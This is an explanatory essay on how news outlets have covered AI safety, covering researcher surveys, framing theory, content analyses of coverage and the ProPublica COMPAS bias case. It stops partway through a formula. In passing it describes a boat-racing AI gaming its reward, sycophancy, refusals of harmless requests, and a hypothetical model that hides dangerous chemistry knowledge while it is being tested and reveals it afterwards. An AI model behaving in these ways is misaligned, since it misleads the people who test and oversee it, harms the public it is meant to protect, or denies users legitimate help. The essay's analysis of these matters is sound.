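# How technology journalism has covered AI safety since 2015, and what it has left out

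## What researchers mean by AI safety and what a news frame is

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Newspapers, broadcasters and technology sites have reported on it since about 2015, covering harms that range from unfair risk scores in criminal courts to human extinction. One complaint about the coverage is that it dwelt on the visible faults of AI products, such as refusing harmless requests, treating groups of people differently and making things up. Critics who make this complaint say the coverage missed what worries many safety researchers most, which is that companies may build capable systems that pursue the wrong goals and that nobody can stop. Checking this complaint requires terms from AI research for the ways a system can go wrong, and terms from the study of journalism for the ways a reporter's choice of facts shapes what readers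 think the problem is.

### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. The classic example comes from 2016, when OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers wanted the program to win races, but they rewarded it for points. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, ramming other boats and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. It scored about 20% higher than human players did on average. The program worked as trained, but the trainers had measured the wrong thing.

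The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the general worry about advanced AI as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues presented his argument to AI researchers in a 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Forty-one percent called the problem very important, and another 13% called it one of the most important in the field. Most did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

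The boat harmed nobody, partly because its makers could switch it off. In a loss of control, that kind of intervention no longer works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The report's senior advisers include both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology. Writers differ on how sudden or how bad a loss of control would have to be, so the phrase can mean quite different things in a headline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades it in levels, describes it as likely to develop gradually, and reserves the highest level for cases where corrective measures have stopped working and the harm is large. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had something starker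 in mind in September 2026, when he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible" loss in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

### Refusals, bias and hallucination

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Its developers then train it on ratings of its answers so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. The faults that news readers know best come from these two stages.

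Refusals come mostly from the second. Developers show the model requests that it should decline, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and reward it for declining. The model generalises from those examples and can pick up the wrong feature. If nearly every training request containing the word "kill" was harmful, the model may also decline to explain how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Developers can make the model stricter, which turns away more innocent users, or looser, which helps more dangerous ones. Some companies also run separate filters around the model, so a refusal that users attribute to the chatbot may have come from another program.

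Bias here means that a system's errors or outputs differ systematically between groups of people. Much of it comes from the training text. If that text usually pairs nurses with "she" and engineers with "he", a model that predicts words well will reproduce the pairing. Models also tend to give worse answers to questions written in dialects that are rare in the text. Further training can add bias, because the people who rate answers have their own preferences and because developers who try to correct a bias sometimes overcorrect.

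A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Learning to predict the next word teaches a model to write plausible text, and an invented birthday for an obscure scholar is as plausible as the true one. Later training may reinforce this. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that gives that answer, just as guessing on a multiple-choice exam earns a student more points than leaving blanks.

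Researchers disagree about whether these faults have anything to do with misalignment. Some consider them ordinary product faults, each with its own cause and repair, such as broader data for bias, a search tool for hallucination, or a better-placed threshold for refusals. On this view, a model that invents a court case lacks knowledge, and models gain knowledge with each release. Surveys often sort worries in this way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) put bias, "performance" (which includes hallucination), and "alignment and control" in separate categories.

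On the other view, all of these are milder versions of the boat example. The trainers rewarded a stand-in for what they wanted, such as likely text, raters' approval or high test scores, and got the stand-in instead. OpenAI's 2022 paper on teaching models to follow instructions took this view, describing untruthful, toxic and unhelpful answers as signs that the models were not aligned with their users.

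Hallucination should decrease as models become more capable if it comes from missing knowledge. But if it comes from training that rewards whatever raters like, a more capable model may only get better at producing what raters like, whether or not it is true. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them, is the strongest example of the second explanation, because a model will sometimes drop a correct answer once the user voices a different opinion. Bias that comes from sparse data fits the first explanation better. Refusals don't fit either explanation well. A model that turns down a harmless question is doing roughly what the company trained it to do but failing the person who asked, so whether it is misaligned depends on whose intention counts.

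Whether the faults are separate or related changes what the press can be criticized for. A newspaper that covered invented court cases but ignored misalignment skipped a subject if the faults are separate. If they are related, it was covering misalignment all along but leaving out the cause.

### A contested name

Some people use "AI safety" to mean work on every kind of harm from AI, while others use it mainly for work on misalignment and catastrophe.

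Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for the wide sense. They say that tying the field to extinction risk may exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it differently, lead the public to think the field is about nothing else, and turn people who doubt the extinction arguments against safety measures in general. To find out what the field does, they searched two databases of scholarly papers, added works they found through influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 papers to 383 by reading them. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail on messy or unusual data. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which includes systems that resist correction and the few papers that address extinction directly.

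This is good evidence that much safety engineering has nothing to do with extinction, but weaker evidence about what self-described safety researchers worry about. The search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so the results included a large body of statistical work on noisy data that its authors may never have thought of as AI safety. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums, where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. They add that they do not mean to play down extinction risk.

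In the narrow sense, "AI safety" means the study of catastrophic risk. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to "core AI safety concepts", and that the experts least familiar with AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe. This finding makes sense only under the narrow definition, since an engineer who has spent ten years making image classifiers robust would otherwise count as thoroughly familiar with AI safety. It doesn't establish whether familiarity makes people more worried or worried people read more about the subject. Critics of the field also use the narrow sense. O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, criticize an "AI safety" focus on long-term, speculative risks.

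Official documents tend to use the wide sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives loss of control one of five headings in its chapter on assessing risk. The choice of definition may matter less to working researchers than the dispute over it suggests. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, which they defined, with examples, as research aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example about bias, which made no difference to the answers. In 2023, 70% wanted more priority for such research, up from 49% in 2016.

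### How worried AI researchers are

News stories about extinction risk often cite a survey, and the figure most of them quote comes from that same 2023 study by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, offered payment, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". 2,778 people responded, a response rate of 15% according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

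In the survey, different random groups of respondents answered differently worded questions about extinction. One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and 47% of them put the chance at 10% or more. Another group estimated the probability of about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The higher median is odd, because loss of control is only one way AI might cause extinction and cannot be more likely to do so than all the ways combined. The researchers evidently had no settled estimate, and the wording influenced their answers.

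Little of this reached the headlines. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the January 2024 headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers thought there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. They omitted the word "disempowerment" and the spread of opinion behind the median.

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, object to asking researchers for probabilities, which they argue treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Their own survey, in June and July 2024, asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% concerned existential risk and 4.0% alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs; bias drew 4.5%. They invited 99,516 people who had recently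 published AI papers and report a response rate of 7.6%, though that figure matches the number who started the survey. The final analysis includes 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

One of the survey's authors then wrote it up under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, which claims more than the survey question can support. Someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still name misinformation as the top worry, because misinformation is already here. The two surveys' findings are more alike than their publicity suggests. False information also drew the most concern in the AI Impacts survey, where 86% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

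In both surveys, the people who replied may differ from those who did not. AI Impacts answers that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. That is evidence against the idea that worried activists produced the result, but it also shows that many of the estimates came from people with no considered view. The result can depend heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered nearly the same question before it began and gave a median between 40% and 60%.

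All these researchers, except the Harvard audience, answered before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. A more recent survey suggests greater unease. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of the AI Impacts respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two questions differ too much for the results to show a trend.

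### Frames and agendas

The headlines about the 5% were accurate enough, but they still left readers with a particular picture. Communication scholars call this framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a matter and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a certain understanding of it. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, judge those responsible and suggest a remedy. A single sentence can do several of these things, and a story need not do all four. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters picked out civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and American support for the other side as the remedy.

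Suppose, for example, that a city buys an AI system to clear a backlog of housing applications, and the developer has trained it to close as many files a day as it can. Within a week the backlog is gone. Then a caseworker discovers that the system sent thousands of applicants a complicated letter with a two-day deadline and recorded everyone who missed it as having withdrawn. Most of them speak little English. Two newspapers report the story without factual errors.

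| | "City's AI shuts out immigrant families" | "AI told to clear backlog got rid of the applicants" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Immigrants lost their place in the queue | A system hit its target and defeated the target's purpose |
| Cause | An English-only letter that nobody had tried out on applicants | Training that rewarded closed files, however they came to be closed |
| Judgement | The city was careless with vulnerable people | The developer never looked for shortcuts |
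| Remedy | Reopen the files, translate the letter, check results by group | Change the reward, test before release, let staff halt the system |

If the city acts only on the first story, it will translate the letter, but the system may start closing files in some other way. Acting only on the second may lead it to fix the reward without ever asking why the harm fell on the people it did. Entman thinks that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, because on most public questions most people don't work out a missing cause or remedy for themselves. Quoting a dissenter near the end of the story does little to change this. Entman distinguishes between scattering opposing facts through a report and offering a second frame that readers are equally likely to notice.

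Entman cites a well-known experiment that supports the idea that selection alone can influence people. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When told that one programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but 22% did when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. News readers have prior beliefs and other sources, though, and Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

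Framing concerns how the press presents an issue, while agenda-setting concerns which issues it presents and how prominently. Maxwell McCombs and Donald L. Shaw introduced the term "agenda-setting" in 1972. They had asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most in the 1968 presidential campaign, and compared the answers with the news those voters were getting. The two rankings of issues matched closely. McCombs and Shaw concluded that readers learn how important an issue is from how much space a story gives it and where the story appears. But we can't tell from the match alone whether voters followed the press or editors followed the voters. Later studies also looked at which features of an issue the news makes prominent, which brought agenda-setting research closer to the study of frames, as Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) note in *Agenda-Setting Research*.

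The complaint that the press missed misalignment could thus be about the agenda (the press ran too few stories) or the frame (it ran plenty of stories but named some other cause). Counting articles can test the first claim but is a poor test of the second, because a count gives a passing mention in the last paragraph the same weight as a headline.

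## Who reports on AI, whom they quote and which risks they cover

Researchers usually test claims about news coverage by content analysis, sorting a sample of stories into categories and counting the stories in each. They have done this for AI since the mid-2010s. Their results are fairly consistent on whom reporters quote and how much AI news is business news, but less consistent on which risks the press covered, partly because each team drew up its own list of risks.

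### Coverage before ChatGPT

Fear of losing control of AI has appeared in newspapers for decades, though never often. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched all of the more than three million articles the New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and marked any hopes and concerns it expressed. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled after the 1980s, but the workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

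The count of 231 may be too high. A paragraph counted if at least one of its three readers marked it as expressing the concern, and the definition of the concern cited Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the Terminator films, so a film review could qualify. Fast and Horvitz checked the one-vote rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Some of the mentions did come from scientists, though. One of the paper's examples is a 2009 story about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz, who works at Microsoft, had helped to organise that debate.

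For most of the 2010s, newspapers covered AI most often as a business story. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analyzed 399 articles published in five US newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Business and the economy was the main topic of 35% of the articles, science and technology of 24%, and threats of 9%. The risks mentioned most often were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and privacy.

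The students also scored how specific each article was about the risks it raised. Articles tended to go into some detail about misuse, ethical problems and job losses, more than they did about any of AI's benefits. They generally did not do so for threats to human existence or AI running out of control. In Entman's terms, the frame included a problem but not its cause, so a reader of these newspapers could learn that some people feared AI might end humanity without learning how it would happen.

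British coverage focused even more on business. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI stories in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles covered industry products, announcements and initiatives, ranging from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy. Ethical questions came up often, but the researchers wrote that articles "identify ethical topics or questions, but then stop before going further" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?*).

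At least one early study found more alarm. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware study of three newspapers and a cable news network, found that the two most common frames were "social progress" and "Pandora's box" (science running out of control), though most of the stories were positive. A 2023 review by Brause and colleagues of 30 studies of AI in the media also found that economic and business angles predominated.

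By the early 2020s, coverage had become slightly more negative. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded all 208 articles with AI as a central topic in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. In 46% of the articles, AI's benefits were presented as outweighing its costs, and in 37% its costs were presented as outweighing its benefits. The most common complaint, found in 53%, was that AI did not work very well. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and writers who used it were usually criticising it.

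### Whom reporters quote

Journalists quote people from companies more than anyone else. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, 65% of articles cited someone from a business and 29% cited a scientist. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* found that a third of individual sources in British coverage came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Most of these industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers, and Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the British articles. *Contending Frames*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked for four broad ways of framing AI. In the articles that used one of them, political leaders and technology executives were named most often, ahead of academics and computer scientists.

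Stories that quote companies tend to be friendlier, though the quotes may not be the cause. Vicsek and colleagues separated sources with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers describing their own systems, from everyone else. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Articles that quoted former company employees, such as Timnit Gebru, former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, were mostly negative, as were seven of the eight articles that quoted an activist.

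These figures don't show that the sources changed the reporters' minds, because a story's subject may explain both its quotations and its tone. A reporter writing about a useful new product, for example, will naturally call the people who made it. In 21% of the stories where every source had a stake, the coverage was still mainly negative because the journalist supplied the criticism. This was much more common at the New York Times than at the Wall Street Journal.

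### Coverage after ChatGPT

The number of stories about AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and their tone grew darker. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found more emphasis on risk than before. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins read 671 headlines that UK news outlets ran between January and May 2023, and the largest group warned of impending danger. These dangers ranged from cheating in schools to extinction, however, and Roe and Perkins thought the coverage was more nuanced than a split between positive and negative.

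North American news outlets are often negative about subjects other than AI, which makes their negative coverage of AI hard to interpret. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) analyzes 12,924 articles, about 8,900 of them on AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models identified each article's moral and classified its tone. In North America, 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere, but so were 41% of the North American articles on other subjects. North American AI articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, though the gap shrank to 5 points when the researchers controlled for tone.

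This is a good reason not to treat a negative AI story as evidence of unusual worry about AI. But the comparison has a weakness, because the printed instructions have the models assess how each story portrays AI, which is an odd thing to assess in an article on something else.

The best evidence on which risks the press covered comes from two studies by the same three researchers. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out articles that reported some harm from AI, 16,312 in all, and to sort the harms. Half of those articles raised societal risks, chiefly economic harm and the use of AI to deceive people. A third raised legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination. Existential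 risks came up in 7.2%, or just under 3% of all the articles gathered.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered the same period in six countries but used a different list of risks, which MIT researchers had compiled from 56 earlier lists. The category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20% of the American articles that reported a harm. The two studies' figures for dangerous AI differ by a factor of nearly three, probably mostly because the studies used different lists.

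### How the categories decide the result

Suppose a company hires testers to find out whether its new model will help people make nerve agents. The model detects the test and gives harmless answers, but explains the chemistry once it infers that the test is over. A newspaper reports what happened.

In both studies, GPT-4o would read the article, write a one-sentence summary of each harm it found, and put each summary into exactly one category. The table shows four summaries it might write and where each would probably go.

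| Summary of the harm | 27-country study | Six-country study |
|---|---|---|
| The model could teach people to make a nerve agent | Content safety | Malicious actors and misuse |
| The model deceived the people testing it | Societal risks, under "deception/manipulation" | AI system safety |
| Developers could lose control of models that hide their abilities | Existential risks | AI system safety |
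| The company's safety tests are unreliable | A category missing from the published results | AI system safety |

If the reporter concentrates on the chemistry, the article counts as a story about content safety or misuse. One quotation from a researcher who fears losing control of such systems would also make it count as a story about existential risk. If GPT-4o classifies the article mainly by the word "deceived", the 27-country study would count it under societal risks, alongside stories about job losses and fake election videos. That classification would be wrong, because the deception category covers people who use AI to deceive, but the mistake is easy to make.

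The 27-country study has no suitable category for misalignment that falls short of catastrophe. Allaham and colleagues define existential risk as the possible extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation, which excludes a lab test that went wrong. They put some stories about misaligned AI in that category, but mainly those that described a threat to humanity. The safety category in the six-country study is too broad, because it covers both AI that pursues its own goals and AI that simply works badly. Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning American outlets in this category wrote about weak guardrails and unreliable systems, while right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and loss of control.

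Sorting harms by machine adds further errors. For the 27-country study, the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own hand-sorting of 1,060 harms. GPT-4o caught 95% of the existential harms, but a quarter of those it labelled existential belonged in other categories. The printed instructions define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently through a copying mistake, and GPT-4o seems to have sorted by the category's name instead of that definition.

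### What the counts say about the complaint

Some people complain that the press dwelt on refusals, bias and hallucination, and others that the coverage was all about doom. The figures below come from the three studies that count risks most closely.

| | Three US newspapers, July 2021 to June 2022 | 27 countries, January 2022 to October 2024 | US outlets, January 2022 to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
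| Articles | 208 about AI | 16,312 reporting a harm | 7,983 reporting a harm |
| Most common risk | Technical shortcomings, 53% | Economic harm, 25% | Socioeconomic and environmental harm, 37% |
| Bias | 25% | 13% | 20%, including toxic content |
| False statements by AI | No separate figure | Left out | 20%, including other misinformation |
| Runaway AI or extinction | 9% | 7% | No separate figure |

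None of the studies has a category for refusals. Stories about them would have fallen under shortcomings or user experience, if anywhere, so the counts don't show whether the press wrote too much about refusals.

Bias got steady attention but was never the main subject, and the word covered very different stories. In the United States, right-leaning outlets raised discrimination and toxic content in 36% of their articles on AI harms, compared with 25% for left-leaning outlets. Many of the right-leaning outlets' stories alleged that AI was biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets were more likely to write about a mortgage algorithm that turned down Black applicants or a face-recognition error that led to a wrongful arrest.

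Coverage of hallucination is harder to judge. Allaham and colleagues left it out of their main results because GPT-4o found only 56% of the cases that they had found by hand. Their appendix gives a rough count of 2,464 harms in the category that contains hallucination, compared with 1,647 for existential risk.

The complaint is fairly accurate about what was missing, at least until late 2024. Wherever anyone counted runaway AI and extinction separately, they appeared in fewer than a tenth of the articles. It is less accurate about what the press covered instead. That part fits the elite newspapers of 2021 and 2022, which wrote a great deal about AI's failings and a fair amount about bias. After ChatGPT, jobs, scams, deepfakes and elections took up more of the coverage.

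The counts give almost no support to the idea that coverage was mostly about doom. The best evidence for it comes from British headlines in early 2023. People read many more headlines than articles, so a few months of frightening headlines could leave a strong impression even if the articles beneath them were mostly about something else.

Whether 7% is too little depends on what one compares it with. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about the same share of AI researchers named existential risk or alignment and control as their biggest worry. By that standard the press was about right, although mentioning a risk in an article is a much lower bar than naming it as your biggest worry. Someone who takes the 5% figure from the AI Impacts survey seriously will think a risk of that size deserved far more coverage. The counts can't settle this, and none includes articles published after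 October 2024.

### Newsroom conditions

AI coverage leans on companies partly because company news is easy to report. A product launch comes with a date, a spokesperson and often something to try out. Checking whether a company's safety tests work can take weeks and needs a reporter who understands the tests. Such reporters have become scarcer, and J. Scott Brennen, who led the British study, cited cuts in specialist reporting, including science and technology, as part of the background to his findings. Chuan and colleagues found that 61% of the articles they studied dealt with a single event or example, such as a press conference, and only 27% with AI's broader effects. These conditions discourage coverage of risks that build up over years without an event to report.

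Reporters' reliance on AI companies for access makes this worse. The few companies that build the most advanced systems decide who gets an early look at a model or an interview with the chief executive, so a reporter who depends on these favours has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Insiders can also have strong reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing employees to agree not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI released them from these agreements after the story came out.

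Many publishers now do business with the AI companies they cover. The Associated Press, the Financial Times, News Corp, Vox Media and The Atlantic agreed in 2023 or 2024 to license their articles to OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission, and later licensed its work to Amazon. A licensing deal might make a newsroom's coverage of an AI company gentler, and a lawsuit might make it harsher.

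The timing is evidence against the simplest version of this suspicion. News Corp owns the Wall Street Journal, which was the most favourable to AI of the three papers that Vicsek and colleagues studied. But the articles they studied date from 2021 and 2022, about two years before News Corp's deal. The New York Times was publishing more negative than positive articles about AI well before it sued. Deals also don't always prevent criticism. When The Atlantic signed with OpenAI, it published "A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI" by Damon Beres, one of its editors. A proper test would compare the same newsroom's stories before and after a deal, though it would still miss the stories that nobody proposed.

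### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, is trying to ease the shortage of specialist reporters. It trains journalists in how AI works and pays them a stipend to work in newsrooms for about a year, so editors who could not afford an AI reporter can have one.

Critics object that the Tarbell Center's funders have a position on AI risk. One of them, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has spent heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. A company in an unflattering story by a Tarbell fellow can fairly point out that the reporter's stipend comes partly from people who think the company's work is dangerous. The center replies that funders have no say in what fellows write and that editors at the host newsrooms decide what to publish.

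That reply addresses the crude version of the objection, in which a donor orders a story, but it is less convincing about the choice of subject. Choosing reporters for their interest in AI and teaching them about its risks will probably lead to more stories about those risks, even if nobody interferes with a draft. A donor can therefore influence which subjects get covered without controlling how they are covered. Whether that is bad depends on whether the subject was getting too little attention before, which is what the two sides disagree about.

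Newsrooms take money like this for other subjects too. The Associated Press expanded its climate reporting in 2022 with more than $8 million from foundations. It has also taken money for AI coverage from the Omidyar Network, which is concerned more with corporate power than with extinction. A newsroom that turns down every grant is still subject to influence, since it will get much of its AI news from companies with products to sell. Disclosing the funding next to the story would help readers judge it for themselves.

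### What reporters should do

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the Tarbell Center's AI policy publication Transformer, thinks the press is neglecting advanced AI much as it once neglected climate change. His job gives him a stake in the argument, though people on the other side have one too. The comparison has force because when a problem takes years to fix, newspapers that wait for visible damage inform their readers too late for the easiest remedies.

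The climate case is also a warning that editors can take up a subject and still cover it misleadingly, however many stories they run. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that just over half of a sample of American newspaper articles on global warming gave roughly equal weight to human and natural causes, long after most climate scientists had settled on human ones.

But when the press was treating the causes of global warming as an open question, scientists already had temperature records and a well-understood physical mechanism. AI researchers have nothing comparable for human extinction from AI, and they disagree widely about how likely it is. A reporter would misrepresent the field by treating the danger as either settled or a fringe belief.

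Charlie Warzel, a staff writer at The Atlantic, wants the press to stick to what AI can do now, and there are good reasons to do so. Nobody can check a forecast when it appears, and companies that need investors have an interest in making their products sound world-changing, even if frightening. Reporters who repeat such claims may be doing the companies' marketing for them while neglecting people AI has already harmed.

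Warzel and Hashim agree more than they seem to. AI models can already deceive their examiners in tests, so Warzel's rule allows stories about such tests, and Hashim wants more of them. They disagree about whether the reporter should also explain what the same behaviour might mean in a much more capable system. Leaving that out limits the story to what someone has observed, but it may also leave readers with no idea why the researchers ran the test.

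How fast AI is changing also matters. If it changes slowly, a paper that covers only present-day AI will still give readers plenty of warning. But if it changes within months, its current abilities may be out of date before the public understands them, and Hashim's worry about lateness becomes much more serious.

Warzel's rule would restrict optimists at least as much as pessimists, though. Of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 41% compared the present with the future, and the great majority of those comparisons predicted that AI would get better.

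## The ProPublica investigation of biased risk scores, 2016

In May 2016 the American nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The headline called the software "biased against blacks". It was the kind of story Warzel asks for, about what a system already does to people. The article opened with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, and they dropped both when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later Borden faced no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking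 into a warehouse.

### How ProPublica tested the score

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, based the scores on 137 questions, such as whether a parent had ever gone to jail and how many of the defendant's friends took illegal drugs. None of the questions was about race. A score of 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward judges saw the scores when they decided whom to release before trial, and judges in some other places saw them at sentencing. In 2014 Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, had warned that such scores might bring bias into the courts and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. ProPublica did its own study because the commission had not done one.

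ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters filed a public records request with the county sheriff and received the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched scores to records by name and date of birth. Mistyped names and dates caused wrong matches in about 3.75% of a random sample of 400.

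To count errors, the reporters followed Northpointe's own guide and defined reoffending as a new offence within two years. In practice this meant a new arrest, not counting traffic tickets and missed court dates. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, so a false positive was someone with such a score who was not arrested again, and a false negative was someone with a low score who was.

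| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People with two years of records | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positives, as a share of those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negatives, as a share of those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

The gap remained when the reporters counted only high scores, rather than medium and high scores, as predictions of crime. The false positive rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. After the reporters adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to score medium or high.

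Other parts of the analysis were weaker. The story called the score "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" because 61% of the people it flagged reoffended. But about 45% of all the defendants reoffended, so only about 45% of those flagged by a coin toss would have done so. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a mistake in the two-year data. ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whom its cutoff date should have excluded, which made reoffending look more common than it was. The mistake doesn't affect the false positive rates, because those are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

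### Northpointe's reply

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the finding of racial bias. It said that ProPublica's statistics ignored the different rates at which the two groups reoffended, and that the scores were equally accurate for both. The last row of the table gives the company some support. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) found further support when they reanalysed ProPublica's data for the Washington Post in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. Among defendants who scored 7, for example, 60% of the white ones and 61% of the Black ones reoffended. Statisticians call such a score equally well calibrated for the two groups, meaning that a judge can interpret a 7 the same way for a defendant from either.

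Both sides had their numbers right, and a small example shows how this is possible. Suppose two groups of 100 defendants each receive a score of either high or low. In both groups, 60% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers reoffend, so the score is equally well calibrated for each group. But 70 people in group A score high, and only 30 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers who reoffend | 42 | 18 |
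| High scorers who do not | 28 | 12 |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 9 | 21 |
| Low scorers who do not | 21 | 49 |
| All who reoffend | 51 | 39 |
| False positive rate | 28 of 49, or 57% | 12 of 61, or 20% |
| False negative rate | 9 of 51, or 18% | 21 of 39, or 54% |

Groups A and B reoffend at the same rates as Black and white defendants, respectively, in ProPublica's data. Group A has more high scorers because more of its members reoffend, but four in ten of those high scorers don't. These false positives also make up a larger share of the people who don't reoffend, since group A has only 49 such people. The county could lower group A's false positive rate by relabelling some of its high scorers as low. But most of the people it relabelled would reoffend, so low scorers in group A would then be more likely to reoffend than low scorers in group B.

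Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the conflict into one formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

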